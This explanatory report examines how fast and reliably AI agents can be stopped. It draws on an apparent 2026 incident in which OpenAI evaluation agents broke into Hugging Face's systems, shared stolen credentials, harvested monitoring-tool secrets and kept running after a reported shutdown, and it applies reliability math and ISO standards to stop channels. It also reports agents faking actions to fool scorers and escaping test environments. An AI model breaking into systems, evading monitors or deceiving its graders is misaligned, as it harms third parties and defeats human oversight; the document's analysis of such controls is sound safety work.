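| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and repairs it, then resumes the evaluations |
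| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alarm reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation completely |
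| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work involving this family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family still running and stops it |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, because they ran on its computers. Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. The cloud company Modal could have cut them off from a customer's workspace that the agents had taken over and were using as a base. Hugging Face contacted Modal about this on 13 July. But Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It therefore could not know whom to ask for a shutdown.

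OpenAI recognised its own agents a week after the attack had ended. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Dangerous sessions were not rare enough to explain the delay. METR reports that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the detector from the earlier example would have raised about 1,190 real alarms and only 29 false ones. OpenAI had software that reads the reasoning a model writes down while it works (its chain of thought), but had not connected that software to these evaluations.

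The decision step also failed on 27 June, when people had an alarm and knew which evaluation had caused it but let the evaluation continue. Stopping that run might not have been enough, however. OpenAI shut down the service the agents were using on 5 July, then restarted the evaluations two days later. The people in charge had not realised that the agents were communicating, although a team had seen signs of this in May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

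On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first stop. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Confirming the safe state took longest, because another version of the model was still running six days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down.

The largest interruption of the attack may have been an accident, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack yet. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably ended them, but does not know which.

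### Would the new rules have been fast enough?

OpenAI has since connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that alerts staff, and aims to alert them within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, and it resembles the rule Knight Capital lacked, to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards.

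The agents first extracted production credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, had shared them on their message board by 05:04, and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07. If the monitor had detected the extraction immediately and both half-hours had run out, the pause would have come at 05:38, too late to keep other agents from seeing the credentials but more than ten hours before the first commands. The pause would also have had to cover every agent that could read the message board, not just the one that triggered the alarm.

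*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to make the monitor better at catching this type of behaviour, so the monitor could catch this incident and still miss the next one. The report also gives no false alarm rate for the monitor. And the claim covers only the first step, alerting people, which the alarm of 27 June also did.

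### How engineers rate a protection that is rarely used

A rarely used stop channel can break without anyone noticing, so safety engineers estimate its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will fail in an emergency.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate $\lambda$, and a test every $\tau$ years finds and repairs them. At a time $t$ after the last test, the probability that the protection is already broken is about $\lambda t$, as long as this number is small. An emergency can come at any point between two tests, so the average is

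$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

If the refund agent's stop channel develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, $\lambda$ is 0.1 per year. Testing the channel once a year gives a PFD of 5 per cent, and testing it every month gives about 0.4 per cent.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such protections into four safety integrity levels. For a protection needed at most once a year, level 1 means a PFD between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means a PFD between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Monthly tests would move the stop channel from the level 1 range to the level 2 range, but to qualify for level 2 it would also have to meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and develop the system.

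The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose the shop's monthly test checks that the button sends its command, but not that the payment company then rejects a refund. If the test misses a fifth of all faults and the shop replaces the whole channel only every five years, the missed faults alone add

$$\frac{0.02 \times 5}{2} = 5\%$$

The PFD is then about 5.3 per cent, slightly worse than with one complete test a year. A drill should therefore continue until the payment company has refused a small test refund.

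### When two safeguards fail together

If one stop channel fails on 1 per cent of demands, adding another of the same quality seems to reduce the risk to about 1 in 10,000. This is true only if the two fail independently. Engineers often assume that some share $\beta$ of failures has a common cause that disables both channels. With $\beta = 5\%$, the probability that both fail is

$$\underbrace{0.05 \times 0.01}_{\text{common cause}} + \underbrace{(0.95 \times 0.01)^2}_{\text{by chance}} \approx 0.0006$$

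The extra channel makes the protection about 17 times better instead of 100 times. Common causes account for most of the remaining risk, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

For AI systems, likely common causes include a shared login service, a shared cloud region and a shared administrator. Two detectors built on the same language model may also overlook the same things. A capable agent can itself be a common cause because, unlike rust in a valve, it can seek out the backup after disabling the main control. The agents that obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool might have used them to switch it off. OpenAI concludes that each goal needs several independent controls, and that defenders should expect models to attack those controls. A value of $\beta$ from a refinery can't describe this risk, because the risk depends on what the agent can do and what it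 is trying to achieve.

### What 300 successful drills prove

If a protection fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent drills in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit for $p$ with 95 per cent confidence, one looks for the value at which such a perfect record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

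After 300 drills without a failure, the shop can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. At one drill a week, this takes almost six years. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the upper limit of level 3, the shop needs 3,000 drills without a failure. For the upper limit of level 4, it needs 30,000. With one failure in 300 drills, it can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 per cent.

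In Munirathinam's experiment, the program that ended an agent's loop worked in all 120 trials. Even if those trials were independent, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2.5 per cent.

Real emergencies are usually too rare to measure how reliably a detector catches them. If the detector in the earlier example caught all ten dangerous sessions, that would show only that it misses fewer than about 26 per cent of them. For a more precise estimate, its operator would have to add several hundred artificial dangerous sessions to the normal traffic without telling the reviewers. This test would also measure how often the reviewers act on the alarm.

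A program can start a copy of the refund agent, stop it and check the result thousands of times in a night. These automated drills mainly test the executing and confirming steps. The steps that failed in the Hugging Face case take more effort to test because they depend on people, such as a tired employee who has to find her password.

### Why the formulas fit AI systems imperfectly

The formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) was made for parts that break at random and at a steady rate. A programming error, however, is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so testing the same conditions every month reveals nothing new.

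Past performance is also a poor guide to reliability when conditions change. Waymo's assistants had answered requests from its cars on many ordinary days before the San Francisco power cut, but that record was of little use in predicting how well they would respond on an evening when so many cars needed help at once.

Updates make old evidence less useful. If the supplier releases a new model every three months, weekly drills yield thirteen results per version. Even if all thirteen drills succeed, the team can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 21 per cent. How much evidence a team may carry over from earlier versions depends on what it tested. Updating the model doesn't change a separate program that cancels credentials, so results for that program should remain valid as long as the new model can't interfere with it. But the team has to start again from zero when testing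 whether the model obeys a written order to stop.

Nor are the trials independent. Suppose 300 drills consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 30 times, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. A common correction treats them as

$$\frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.3} \approx 31$$

independent drills, which raises the limit from 1 per cent to roughly 10. The correlation is itself a guess, because a perfect record contains no failures from which to estimate it. Testing a hundred different scenarios three times each would be much better than testing ten scenarios thirty times.

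Finally, an agent may tamper with the evidence. METR estimates that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified actions, each time as a small experiment, to deceive the automatic scorer of their task. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its own scorers and monitors use. Even so, the results of a shutdown drill, like the operator's logs, should come from a system the agent can't write to.

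### Verification and validation in TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200 states that people can test how effective control is, and that these tests should take the design of the control transfer into account. Its clause 9 separates verification from validation. In general engineering usage, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need.

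Suppose the refund agent's specification says that the stop button must end the harness's loop within two seconds. A button that does this passes verification, but it fails validation if the eighty refunds in the payment company's queue still go out at midnight, because the shop wanted to stop losing money. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that the idea of what software is intended to do is informal and must partly remain so. Testing against a written specification therefore cannot replace asking the shop what it wants to prevent.

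Clause 9 divides controllability tests into functional and non-functional tests. In the usual sense of these terms, a functional test of the refund agent would check whether the button works, and a non-functional test would measure how quickly it works or whether it still works under heavy load. Verification and validation must each produce a documented output, and two annexes give examples.

The clause also includes retrospective validation, which in other industries means judging a system by its past operating records. The Hugging Face timeline is useful for this because it shows that a warning from May failed to reach the people handling an outage in July, which a drill could hardly have revealed.

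An organisation can follow TS 8200 without showing the results to outsiders. A newer draft, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation for AI systems in general. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, could suit a small stop program better than the model it stops. An engineer might prove that every state of the harness has a path to a safe state, but could not prove that an employee will notice a forged receipt.

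### What outsiders were able to check

OpenAI's account of a failed containment is unusually detailed, with times to the minute. It gives one measured response time, the five and a half hours on 19 July, but not the minute at which the last run stopped. OpenAI plans to test its controls automatically. As of August 2026, it had not finished developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type, or automatic termination for when staff don't respond. Fully autonomous shutdown was only an end goal. The report contains no results of shutdown drills, so readers can't tell whether staff would now meet the 30-minute rule.

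The outside investigation did not examine this either. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, and the break-in to OpenAI's systems that led to the alarm of 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

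METR's analysis also had a common-cause problem. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found many errors in this analysis and could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of what it read. The researchers had little choice in the time available, but a model from another developer would have been a useful check.

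The end of the attack is better established than the timing of OpenAI's response, because Hugging Face, the victim, also kept records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face dates the agents' first action to 9 July at 02:28 and the last to 13 July at 14:14. OpenAI dates the break-in itself to 11 July, which is compatible with two days of preparation. The times at which OpenAI's staff saw alarms and stopped runs come only from OpenAI.

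METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Independent investigations would explain failures after they happen. To judge a takeover mechanism beforehand, outsiders would need to know how many drills a company ran, how varied they were, whether staff knew about them in advance, how long each of the five steps took and how many drills failed. A company could publish this information without revealing how its defences work, and an outside evaluator could check it by choosing the date of the next drill.
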